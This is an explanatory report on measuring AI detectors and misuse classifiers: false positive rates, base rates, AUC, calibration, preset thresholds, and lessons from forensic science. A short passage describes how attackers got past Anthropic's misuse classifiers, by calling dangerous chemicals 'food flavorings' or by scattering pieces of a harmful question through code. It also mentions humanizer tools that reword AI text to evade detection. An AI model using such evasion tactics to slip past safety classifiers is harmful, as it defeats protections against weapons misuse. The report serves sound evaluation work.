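# How to measure the reliability of AI detectors as generators improve

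## What detectors do and why their accuracy does not last

An AI detector is a program that scores how likely an item is to have come from a generator, meaning an AI system that produces text, images, audio, video or code. Teachers, editors and online platforms use detectors to tell AI-made material from human-made material. A misuse classifier is a related program that scores whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is of a kind that the company running the system forbids. Developers build and test both on existing material, and users then run them on newer material. A published accuracy figure applies to the older material and may not hold for the newer.

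The most familiar user of a detector is probably a teacher, who pastes in an essay and receives a number or a label based on one. The program has only the text, so its output is an inference from style. Gaines (2025) reported a poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, in which more than 40% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used detection tools in the previous school year. Other ways to establish where an item came from are watermarks, which a generator hides in its own output, and signed metadata, a tamper-evident record of origin attached to a file.

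A company can use a misuse classifier to screen requests for weapons help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small AI systems that check what users ask Claude Fable 5, one of the company's general-purpose models, and what the model produces. When a classifier flags something, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological capability and so is less useful to someone designing a pathogen. Anthropic deliberately made the first version very broad, and it also diverted people with ordinary health questions. A retrained version cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's testing. That figure includes justified diversions, so it is not an error rate.

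### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Detectors and misuse classifiers give each item a score that rises with the estimated likelihood that it is AI-made (for detectors) or harmful (for misuse classifiers). Someone then sets a threshold, and the program flags every item that scores above it.

In an invented example, a detector scores ten essays, five by a generator and five by students. The AI-made essays score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The human-made essays score 0.85, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags four of the five AI-made essays. That share, 80%, is the true positive rate (TPR). The detector also flags one of the five human-made essays, and that 20% share is the false positive rate (FPR). Some sources give the false negative rate instead of the TPR. This is the share of AI-made items the detector misses, and it equals 100% minus the TPR.

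TPR minus FPR is the margin over chance, here 60 percentage points. A program that tossed a coin for each essay would flag about half of each group and have a margin of about zero. A program that flagged everything would also have a margin of zero, even though its TPR would be 100%.

| Threshold | AI-made essays flagged | Human-made essays flagged | TPR | FPR | Margin over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
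| 0.88 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% | 40 points |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 0.55 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |

Lowering a detector's threshold for flagging essays catches more AI-written ones but eventually also falsely accuses more students. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) treats the balance between missed AI essays and false accusations as a choice for whoever sets the policy, since no threshold lets an imperfect detector avoid both.

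The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The curve for the ten essays starts in the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, passes through the four points in the table, and ends in the top right corner, where it flags everything. A detector that guesses follows the diagonal between those corners.

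The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random AI-made item scores higher than a random human-made one. Five AI-made and five human-made essays form 25 pairs. The AI-made essays at 0.95 and 0.90 outscore all five human-made essays, those at 0.80 and 0.60 outscore four each, and the one at 0.30 outscores two. The AI-made essay therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.80. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

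A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many AI-made images, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold the detector uses. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 1.43 million real and AI-made images, provides an example. On images from one generator, a detector called DMID reached an AUC of about 0.92 but caught only 35% of them at its default threshold of 0.5. It usually scored the AI-made images higher than the real ones, but most of them still scored below 0.5.

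The base rate is the share of AI-made items among all items checked. It does not affect TPR, FPR or AUC, but it does affect how likely a flagged item is to be AI-made. In the invented example, the base rate is one half. Suppose that a teacher instead receives 100 essays, ten of them written by generators. At the 0.55 threshold, the detector flags eight of those ten and 18 of the 90 that students wrote, so 18 of the 26 flagged essays were written by students.

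Deployed systems often apply one threshold to the results of another. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, used the commercial text detector Pangram to enforce a rule that people must substantially write their own position papers. Pangram cuts a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, gives each a probability, and flags the window if the probability exceeds 0.75 (NeurIPS, 2026). The paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. With these default windows, 42.7% of the submissions scored 90% or more, compared with 12.7% when the windows were about 100 words long. The organisers adopted the shorter windows, then rejected 178 submissions (18.4%), some on the score alone and others on a lower score combined with further evidence, such as an author's declaration of no AI use. Because changing the window length made such a large difference on the same papers, an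 error rate for Pangram means little without the version and the settings.

### Four reasons why the figures expire

In 2019 OpenAI released a detector for the output of its own GPT-2 model, with a stated accuracy of 95%. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts later evaluations that found much lower rates. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran that detector and three other public ones on scientific abstracts that 23 newer model versions had rewritten. All four detectors missed more than two-thirds of each version's rewrites. Both the generators and the task were new, since a rewritten abstract keeps a human author's content. Several causes of decline often act together like this, and a tester has to separate them to find out which one is at work.

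New generators leave different traces. Nakajima and Mizuno isolated this cause by using the same human-written abstracts throughout. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* before ChatGPT existed and had successive models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. They trained detectors only on a vendor's earlier versions, set each threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, and tested on the next version. The true positive rate stayed above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Just before Muse-Glimmer's release, detection had been above 99%.

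Vocabulary seems to explain much of the pattern. The more two versions differed in word frequencies, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, and GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. This is a correlation, and another property of the models could cause both the vocabulary differences and the detection failures. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A newly updated detector can therefore fail to detect text from older models that people still use.

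Detectors also miss much of the newest models' mathematical writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged at most a quarter of the passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Light retraining improved the study's own detectors. After text from the two models was added, making up about 1.5% of the training data, the text detector's TPR on GPT-6 proofs rose from 27% to 65%, and it still flagged none of the human-written passages.

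A test's age alone seems to matter less. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as detectors on 200 stories that appeared after both models' training had ended, and they did about as well as on older fiction. But the same two models wrote the AI prose in that test, so it included no new generators. Testing for this cause requires unseen generators, meaning ones whose output the developers did not use to train or tune the detector, and a separate TPR for each. An average TPR over the 20 versions that Nakajima and Mizuno tested would still be roughly 80 to 90% and would hide both collapses.

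People also deliberately alter AI text with "humanizers", tools that reword it to pass for human writing. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors in 2025 and found that Pangram stayed accurate on text altered by such tools, while the results of the other three varied from case to case. That finding is weak evidence of how the detectors perform against humanizers released later.

Misuse classifiers face the same pressure from people trying to extract forbidden answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who had a model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and others who split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces and scattered them through computer code. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. A fixed test set cannot measure how much accuracy falls when people adapt in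 this way, even if it includes recent generators, because its items don't change in response to the detector. Measuring that requires an adaptive test, in which someone studies the detector or classifier and keeps changing their material to get past it.

Human-made material also changes, which can raise the FPR even without a new generator. Some of the change comes from AI itself. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises research finding that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. Other writers change their style to avoid suspicion. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that ghostwriter Sally McGraw did so after a prospective client's detection tools flagged a sample she had written herself.

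*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) shows how much style alone can affect a detector's results. It tested 13 detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, each paired with a version corrected by a professional human editor. On the documents written before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. Editing raised it from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT and lowered it from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE. The detectors ran in their public configurations, which probably accounts for some of the extreme values, but the editing effect was measured by comparing the original and edited versions of the same documents.

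Testing for this cause requires recent items known to be human-made, which are hard to find because few texts published after 2022 come with proof that no AI helped. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) instead used known human writing from 2010 to 2020. Even within that decade, detectors trained on labelled examples drifted as the language changed and labelled human writing as AI, which is the more harmful kind of error. Measuring today's FPR requires writing with a verified origin, such as text that people wrote under supervision.

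The remaining cause is that phones, platforms and editors compress, crop and re-encode almost everything before it reaches a detector. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) notes that many standard evaluations of image detectors use clean generator output, so their results may be a poor guide to detection after compression or a screenshot. Gushchin and colleagues processed their test images with chains of up to five changes, drawn from a set of 35. On the hardest processed images, the best conventional detector that had not trained on their data reached an AUC of 0.550, barely better than guessing. Processing generally made conventional detectors miss more AI-made images and flag more real ones. It also changed how detectors ranked. One called UFD trailed DMID on clean images but kept an AUC of about 0.76 after processing, against 0.63 for DMID.

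Processing a video can bias detectors towards calling it real. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) re-encoded clips, halved their resolution, reduced their frame rate and added a synthetic news badge. Detectors built on AI models that handle both images and language leaned further towards "real" as the changes accumulated, and the badge alone pushed them that way, although the scene was unchanged. Testers can measure the effect of processing by scoring each item before and after it. They need to include real items as well as AI-made ones, because processing can also push a genuine photograph's score over the threshold for being labelled AI-made.

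Anyone who has to measure reliability under these conditions, or to judge someone else's measurement, faces a series of tasks:

1. Choose the error rates that matter for the decision at hand.
2. State those rates with enough evidence behind them.
3. Build a test from generators that the detector has not seen.
4. Run repeated rounds in which some teams generate material and others try to detect it, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does in its challenges.
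5. Test detectors of AI output against people who try to evade them.
6. Test misuse classifiers, on harmless requests as well as on attacks.
7. Track how accuracy changes after release.
8. Work out what a reliability figure can and cannot promise.

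## Choosing which error rates to measure

Which error rates to measure depends on what people do with a detector's score and how much harm each kind of mistake causes. A teacher who sends every flagged essay to a disciplinary board can do serious harm with one false flag, so the teacher needs a very low false positive rate (FPR) and can accept missed essays. An online shop that hides flagged product reviews loses little when it hides a genuine one but misleads customers when it leaves fake ones up, so it needs a high true positive rate (TPR). If an editor only reads flagged submissions more closely, a false flag takes some extra reading time.

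How many of the flags turn out to be wrong also depends on the base rate.

### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 5% of them AI-generated, with a detector that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. On average, the detector flags 45 of the 50 AI-generated essays and 9.5 of the 950 that students wrote, so about 17% of its flags are wrong (9.5 out of 54.5).

Students then switch to newer generators, and the TPR falls to 40%. The detector now flags 20 AI-made essays and still flags 9.5 human-made ones, so 32% of the flags are wrong. A flagged student is now almost twice as likely to be innocent, but a university that monitors only the FPR would not notice, because the FPR has not changed.

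For a base rate *b*, the wrong share of flags is

(1 − *b*) × FPR ÷ [*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR].

With the FPR held at 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Base rate | Wrong share of flags at 90% TPR | Wrong share of flags at 40% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 71% |
| 5% | 17% | 32% |
| 20% | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |

The odds that a flagged item is AI-made equal the odds before the check multiplied by TPR ÷ FPR. This ratio is 90 for the original detector and 40 after the decline. To bring the share of flags that are wrong back to 17%, the university would need an FPR of about 0.44% at the lower TPR, but raising the threshold to reach that FPR would reduce the TPR further.

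*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 9.24% for a competitor, OriginalityAI, and points out that most of the documents such a detector flags will be human-made, because people write most documents. If 50 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, that rate would produce about 88 false flags and at most 50 correct ones. Pangram had a commercial interest in the comparison, and Jabarian and Imas later measured OriginalityAI's FPR at under 0.3% on their own material, but the calculation holds for any detector with an FPR that high.

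Few institutions know their base rate. They can estimate it by subtracting the FPR from the share of items the detector flags, then dividing by the difference between the TPR and the FPR. In the first case above, the detector flags 5.45% of essays, and (5.45 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) gives the correct 5%. The estimate fails if the TPR has dropped without anyone noticing. At a TPR of 40%, the detector would flag 2.95% of essays, and the university, still assuming a TPR of 90%, would wrongly conclude that AI use had fallen to about 2%.

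### What counts as an error

An error rate also depends on what counts as a wrong answer, which is harder to define for commercial detectors that return more than two verdicts. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI on passages written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed", and Epoch AI counted that verdict as a miss when AI had written the passage.

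A detector's false positive rate can depend heavily on which verdicts count as a flag and how much confidence is required. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both had very low false positive rates when only an "AI" verdict counted as a flag. When "mixed" verdicts also counted and the required confidence was lower, GPTZero's rate per essay rose about tenfold.

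When each applicant sends several essays, the false positive rate (FPR) per applicant is higher than the rate per essay. With four essays and an FPR of 1% for each, the chance of at least one false flag would be 3.9% if the errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because one person wrote all four essays in one style and the errors are therefore likely to be correlated. A college that penalises applicants for flagged essays needs a direct measurement of the FPR per applicant.

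Text that a person drafted and an AI system polished is harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 before and after light AI editing. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the edited versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. Those flags are correct if the rules forbid all AI assistance, but they are false positives if the rules allow language editing, as many publishers' rules do. In that case, Pangram's FPR is 0% for authors who used no AI and 64% for authors who used it only for light editing.

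Pangram met the strictest possible limit on false positives for untouched abstracts and still flagged most of the lightly edited ones. This counts against Jabarian and Imas's suggestion that schools could mostly avoid flagging students who use grammar tools by choosing a strict limit on false positives. A tester therefore needs a separate group of items for each use of AI that the rules permit.

### Why AUC can mislead

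AUC is popular because it needs no threshold. It equals the average TPR across every FPR from 0% to 100%, but most of those FPRs are too high to use in practice. No school would accept a detector that flags 30% of honest students, yet the detector's TPR at that setting counts as much towards the AUC as its TPR at an FPR of 1%. A detector that caught nothing at FPRs up to 1% and everything above that would have an AUC of 0.99, but it would be useless to a school that tolerates an FPR of at most 1%.

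The usual remedy is to report the TPR at a fixed FPR. The tester sets the threshold so that a chosen share of the human-made items, often 1%, scores above it, then measures the share of AI-made items that also score above it.

Freijedo Aduna, Yaiche and colleagues (2026) show how much the two measures can differ in *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)*. Their detector, SAGE, looks for AI-written peer reviews of research papers. It labels each sentence as an assertion, question, suggestion, expression of feeling or none of these, and scores how subjective the sentence is. A small neural network then processes the sequence of labels and scores. The approach works because assertions make up 84.6% of sentences in AI-written reviews, compared with 73.5% in human ones.

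On 8,848 reviews of papers from two AI conferences, half of them written by people, SAGE reached an AUC of 0.964. It caught 81.4% of the AI-written reviews at an FPR of 5%, but only 54.6% at an FPR of 1%. The paper's tables give lower values for the same test, with an AUC of 0.957 and TPRs of 75.3% and 46.9% at the same FPRs. Both sets of figures show that SAGE catches far fewer AI-written reviews at the lower FPR, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the exact values with caution.

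If 5% of 1,000 reviews are AI-written, a detector set to a 5% false positive rate would flag about 41 AI-written reviews and 47.5 human-written ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. At a 1% false positive rate, it would flag about 27 AI-written reviews and 9.5 human-written ones. The looser setting catches about 13 more AI-written reviews but falsely flags 38 more human-written ones.

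AUC can also hide how detectors compare at a low FPR. Freijedo Aduna and colleagues report AUCs of 0.730 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.957 for SAGE, but at an FPR of 1% the two detectors caught similar shares of the AI-written reviews, 39.7% and 46.9%. Adding SAGE to another detector, Sem-Detect, raised the AUC only from 0.980 to 0.998, but it raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 70.0% to 98.5%. Part of the TPR gain came from refitting, since the same refitting step applied to Sem-Detect's outputs alone raised the TPR to 87.4%.

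Differences between generators also look smaller in AUC than in detection rates at a low FPR. SAGE had an AUC of 0.931 on reviews by Llama 3.1 70B and 0.960 to 0.979 on reviews by the other four generators. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 28.4% of the Llama reviews and between 55% and 68% of the reviews by each of the others.

Deepfake detectors have the same weakness. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports strong AUCs for an image detector and a video detector, but at an FPR of 1% the image detector caught 58% of the fakes and the video detector caught 24%.

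A false positive rate of 1% is only a convention. The right rate depends on the base rate of AI text and on what share of flags the institution can accept being wrong. If 5% of essays are AI-written and the detector catches 90% of them, the false positive rate must be about 0.25% or lower for at most one flag in twenty to be wrong.

### Policy caps and the Chicago study

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, used this kind of limit in a comparison of three commercial text detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and RoBERTa, OpenAI's open-source detector for GPT-2 output.

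The human sample contained 1,992 passages written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each then wrote a counterpart to every passage, matching its topic and length.

The study first applied the same numerical thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, to all four detectors. Pangram flagged no human passages at thresholds of 0.5 and above, and 0.1% at the loosest threshold. OriginalityAI flagged between 0.1% and 0.3%, and GPTZero flagged 0.71% at every threshold. RoBERTa flagged at least 90% of the human passages at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it also caught over 98% of the AI passages, which would look excellent if reported without the false positive rate, but its margin over chance was under 5 percentage points.

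A shared threshold is not a fair basis for comparison, because a score of 0.7 from one company does not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap". The institution chooses the highest FPR it will tolerate, the tester adjusts each detector's threshold until its FPR is at or below that cap, and the detectors then compete on how few AI-made passages they miss. The ranges in this table run across the four generators:

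| Detector | AI passages missed at a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Pangram was the only detector that met the 0.5% cap and caught nearly all AI-generated text. OriginalityAI slightly exceeded the cap, at 0.55%, and its miss rate varied widely by generator and was highest for Claude Opus 4.

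GPTZero's result arises because about 14 of the 1,992 human passages apparently received the same top score as the AI-made ones, so no threshold could separate them. Its FPR could fall below 0.71% only if it flagged nothing. With a cap of 1%, it became the second-best detector for three of the four generators. Since a small change in an institution's tolerance for false positives can reverse a purchasing decision, testers should report results at several caps.

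The study also included a 0.01% cap on the false positive rate, but 1,992 human passages are too few to test it, since a single false flag is a rate of 0.05%. Testing any cap requires enough human-made items and a confidence bound on the measured rate.

The study's ranking may not fully carry over to other documents, partly because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to count the misses. This makes every detector look more accurate than it would on new text. The problem is clearest in a separate comparison, where they gave each detector the threshold that maximised its margin over chance in each genre. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A user checking new documents could not know these values beforehand.

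Short texts were also harder to classify. On about 160 human passages of under 50 words, Pangram's FPR reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, five times the strict cap, although the small sample makes this a rough estimate. Jabarian and Imas expect the results to change as generators and detectors develop, and they recommend regular public audits.

They also compared the cost per AI-made passage caught, which is the fee per passage divided by the share of AI-made passages the detector catches. It was about 2.3 cents for Pangram, 4.2 cents for OriginalityAI and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. These figures leave out the fees for checking human-made passages. If 5% of passages are AI-made, an institution pays to check 20 passages for each AI-made one, which raises Pangram's cost to about 46 cents per AI-made passage caught. Investigating the false flags would probably cost far more.

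### When the score has to be a probability

TPR and FPR are enough when a detector only sorts items into flagged and not flagged. But many users see the detector's score and read "90%" as a 90% chance that AI wrote the text. They are right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the items it scores at 90% are AI-made. Some scores, such as Pangram's percentages for the NeurIPS papers, are not probabilities.

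A detector can rank items perfectly and still give useless probabilities. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary detector that scores every fake image 0.9 and every real one 0.8. Its AUC is 1 because every fake outscores every real image, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags every image as fake.

The Brier score reveals this failure. It is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the truth (1 for AI-made, 0 for human-made). A perfect detector gets 0, and one that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. In the example where fakes score 0.9 and real images score 0.8, each fake contributes 0.01 and each real image 0.64. With equal numbers of both, the Brier score is 0.325, which is worse than always answering 0.5.

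The Brier score squares the differences, so confident mistakes raise it most. The Brier score for the ten invented essays in the earlier example is 0.19, and more than a third of that comes from the human-made essay that scored 0.85. NIST uses the Brier score in its challenges too.

Another common measure, the expected calibration error, groups items by score and averages the gap between the scores in each group and the share of that group's items that are AI-made. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports values between 0.03 and 0.09 for its image detector on most test sets. On one set, mostly fakes that had been manipulated further, the error was 0.479, almost half the probability scale, although the AUC was still 0.872.

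Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a set that is half AI-made, and the detector gives an essay a score of 0.9. On that set, this score means odds of 9 to 1 that the essay is AI-made. In a class where only 5% of essays are AI-made, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%.

A detector can avoid assuming a base rate by reporting a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is AI-made than if it is human-made. The user then supplies the base rate. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) evaluates these ratios with the log-likelihood ratio cost. Lower values are better, and a detector that gives no information because it always returns a ratio of 1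 scores exactly 1.

If a detector's probabilities are calibrated, an institution can derive its threshold from how bad it considers each kind of error. If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed AI-written essay, flagging is worthwhile only when the probability of AI authorship exceeds 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95%. With uncalibrated scores, this calculation doesn't justify a threshold of 0.95.

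### Thresholds set in advance

Even TPR at a fixed FPR favours the detector, because the tester sets the threshold using the labelled test items. Someone using the detector on new material has no labels for it and must choose the threshold beforehand.

Research on detecting fake speech mostly reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the FPR equals the share of fakes that the detector misses. Finding that threshold requires knowing which recordings are fake. *Reality Check* (Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) tested five detectors trained on ASVspoof5, a standard dataset, on In-the-Wild, a set of real and fake celebrity recordings from social media. It compared the threshold calculated from the In-the-Wild labels with three thresholds that a user could have set in advance.

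The table gives F1 scores, a measure that rewards a detector for finding most members of a class while wrongly including few others:

| Detector | Threshold from the test answers | Equal-error threshold from ASVspoof5 | Probability of 50% | Best-F1 threshold from ASVspoof5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST with Wav2Vec2 | 91.4% | 77.6% | 64.7% | 88.1% |
| Nes2Net | 88.8% | 84.8% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Whisper-based | 80.9% | 68.9% | 45.9% | 68.7% |
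| AASIST | 78.1% | 48.6% | 67.0% | 44.0% |
| RawNet3 | 43.4% | 42.7% | 39.6% | 42.9% |

Every detector did worse with a preset threshold than with one chosen using the test answers. The best detector lost between 3 and 27 points, depending on how the threshold was set. AASIST with Wav2Vec2 ranked first when the threshold came from the test answers, but Nes2Net did better with the equal-error threshold from ASVspoof5. On SocialDF, a newer set drawn mostly from Instagram, the detectors did poorly with any threshold because they no longer separated real items from fakes well.

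Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a single frozen detector, the strong speech model SSL-AASIST. Its equal error rate was 0.21% on data like its training data and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a set of social media recordings. The second rate suggests a weakened but usable detector, but with the threshold from the original data, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine In-the-Wild recordings as fake while missing only 0.3% of the fakes. Those genuine recordings scored lower than the ones in the original data, and most fell below the threshold.

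Zhou and Wang prove that rescaling a detector's scores cannot improve its ranking. If the rescaling always keeps higher scores higher, any threshold on the old scores has an equivalent on the new ones that flags the same items, so the ROC curve, AUC and equal error rate stay the same. If a developer reports a better AUC from rescaling alone, there is an error somewhere, such as test answers leaking into the method.

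Rescaling can still move items to the correct side of a fixed threshold. One method treated the top quarter of unlabelled scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then recalibrated the detector on those guesses. On In-the-Wild, it reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. In a second collection, 96% of the recordings were fake, so even the top quarter was mostly fake. The recalibrated detector accepted every recording as genuine, and the average error rose from 17.1% to 50%. None of the seven corrections that Zhou and Wang tried helped on both collections. They tested only one detector, so the corrections may affect others differently, but the proof about ranking applies to all detectors.

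In a sound test, evaluators choose the threshold on separate material, keep it fixed, and then measure both TPR and FPR on the test items. If a developer sets the threshold for an FPR of 1% but the measured FPR is 4%, users need to know the 4% figure.

### Averages across datasets

Developers often test a detector on several datasets, calculate an AUC for each and publish the average. Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AUC Misleads* that this average does not reflect the mixture of sources real users face.

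For example, suppose a detector gives real videos scores of about 0.2 and fakes about 0.4 on dataset A, but about 0.6 and 0.8 on dataset B, which has different compression. The AUC is 1 on each dataset, so the average is also 1. On a platform that receives equal numbers of all four kinds of video, the AUC is 0.75 because the real videos from B outscore the fakes from A. No single threshold separates the real videos from the fakes. A threshold of 0.3 flags half of the real videos, and one of 0.7 misses half of the fakes.

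Nguyen and colleagues propose a replacement called Cross-AUC, which combines the average AUC with a measure of how far apart the detector's scores for real and fake items are. Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, use the same name for a different calculation. They compute an AUC for every pairing of one dataset's real images with another's fakes, then average the results. Readers therefore have to check which definition a reported Cross-AUC figure uses.

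Luo and colleagues' results are more mixed than the substantial drops they describe under their measure. For most of the ten detectors, the average AUC across pairings was almost identical to the ordinary average. Xception, an older detector, went from 0.775 to 0.774. A shift in scores that makes one pairing harder makes the reverse pairing easier, so the two effects can cancel out in the average. The worst pairing was more informative. Forensics Adapter had the highest ordinary average, 0.905, and averaged 0.881 across pairings, but its AUC in the worst pairing was only 0.665.

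A simpler approach is to pool all the test items and apply one threshold, then report the error rates for each dataset separately. Cheng and colleagues did this for face images, using detectors trained on all four datasets. The strongest existing detector, Effort, reached an AUC of 0.895 on the pooled images. At a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 48% of the real images in Celeb-DF and caught almost 99% of the fakes. In WildDeepfake, it wrongly flagged 12% of the real images and caught only 66% of the fakes.

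Evaluators also have to decide how to weight an average across datasets. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) groups related datasets, such as successive versions of Celeb-DF, into families and averages the AUC so that each family counts equally. It also reports an AUC weighted by the number of videos, which the largest datasets dominate, along with the TPR at 1% FPR and the Brier score. Equal weighting suits a developer who wants to know whether a detector can handle many kinds of fakes. A platform would do better to weight each kind by how often its own users upload it.

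## Stating error rates with enough evidence behind them

A detector that flags none of 100 human-written essays has an observed false positive rate (FPR) of 0%. But a detector with a true FPR of 2% would also flag none in about 13% of such samples, so the result is weak evidence that the rate is close to zero. Anyone who publishes an error rate therefore has to state how much evidence supports it. Forensic scientists and their critics argued for years about how to do this, and much of what they worked out applies to detectors.

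### How forensic science came to measure its errors

Fingerprint examiners long told courts that their method was infallible. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit put the method's error rate at one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake. His calculation assumed that every mistake had been discovered. A detector company would go wrong in the same way if it estimated its FPR from the number of flags that students successfully appealed.

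DNA testing undermined such claims. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to the US president by his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, says that DNA evidence had exonerated 342 people by then, many of whom had been convicted after faulty testimony from forensic experts. It also describes a 2002 FBI review in which DNA testing showed that 11% of the hairs examiners had matched under a microscope actually came from different people.

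PCAST concluded that a declared match has no value as evidence until someone has measured how often the method is wrong. When a method depends on human judgement, researchers cannot inspect its steps, so PCAST asked for black-box studies. In these studies, researchers give many examiners many comparisons whose answers the researchers know, then count the wrong conclusions.

PCAST found only two properly designed black-box studies of fingerprint examiners. In the first, FBI scientists and their collaborators showed 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. To make the pairs from different fingers difficult, they searched a database of 58 million prints for close lookalikes. The Miami-Dade police ran the second study without such a search, which should have made it easier, but their examiners made far more errors. The table shows false matches among the conclusive answers on pairs from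 different fingers:

| Study | False matches | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% (1 in 604) | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 4.2% (1 in 24) | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Miami-Dade, without 35 apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% (1 in 137) | 1.4% (1 in 73) |

The upper 95% confidence bound is roughly the highest true error rate consistent with the results. PCAST wanted juries to hear this figure because it worried mainly that they would underestimate the rate of false matches. It also rejected the third row of the table, since researchers in a validation study should not remove errors after seeing the results. A detector company breaks this rule if it looks again at the human-written texts its product flagged, decides that some were "probably AI-assisted", and drops them. Testers should check the origin of every text before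 the test.

Some firearms studies had a flaw that detector tests can share. Examiners matched bullets or cartridge cases to a set of guns that always included the right one, so they only had to pick the closest. Four such studies together recorded 2 false matches in 10,230 answers. The Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory, gave each examiner separate problems with no guarantee of a match, and recorded 22 false matches in 1,443 conclusive answers. A detector test has the same flaw if it presents essays in pairs, one by a person and one by an AI system, and counts how often the detector picks the AI one, because a teacher checking a single essay has no guarantee that AI wrote it.

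Prosecutors, the FBI and many practitioners objected to PCAST's demands. The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016) complained that PCAST had imposed its criteria unilaterally, without citing any authority for them. The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had not explained how many black-box studies a method needs. Others argued that a method's reliability could rest on its examiners' training, experience and certification. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) replied that none of them had named another way to establish such a method's reliability.

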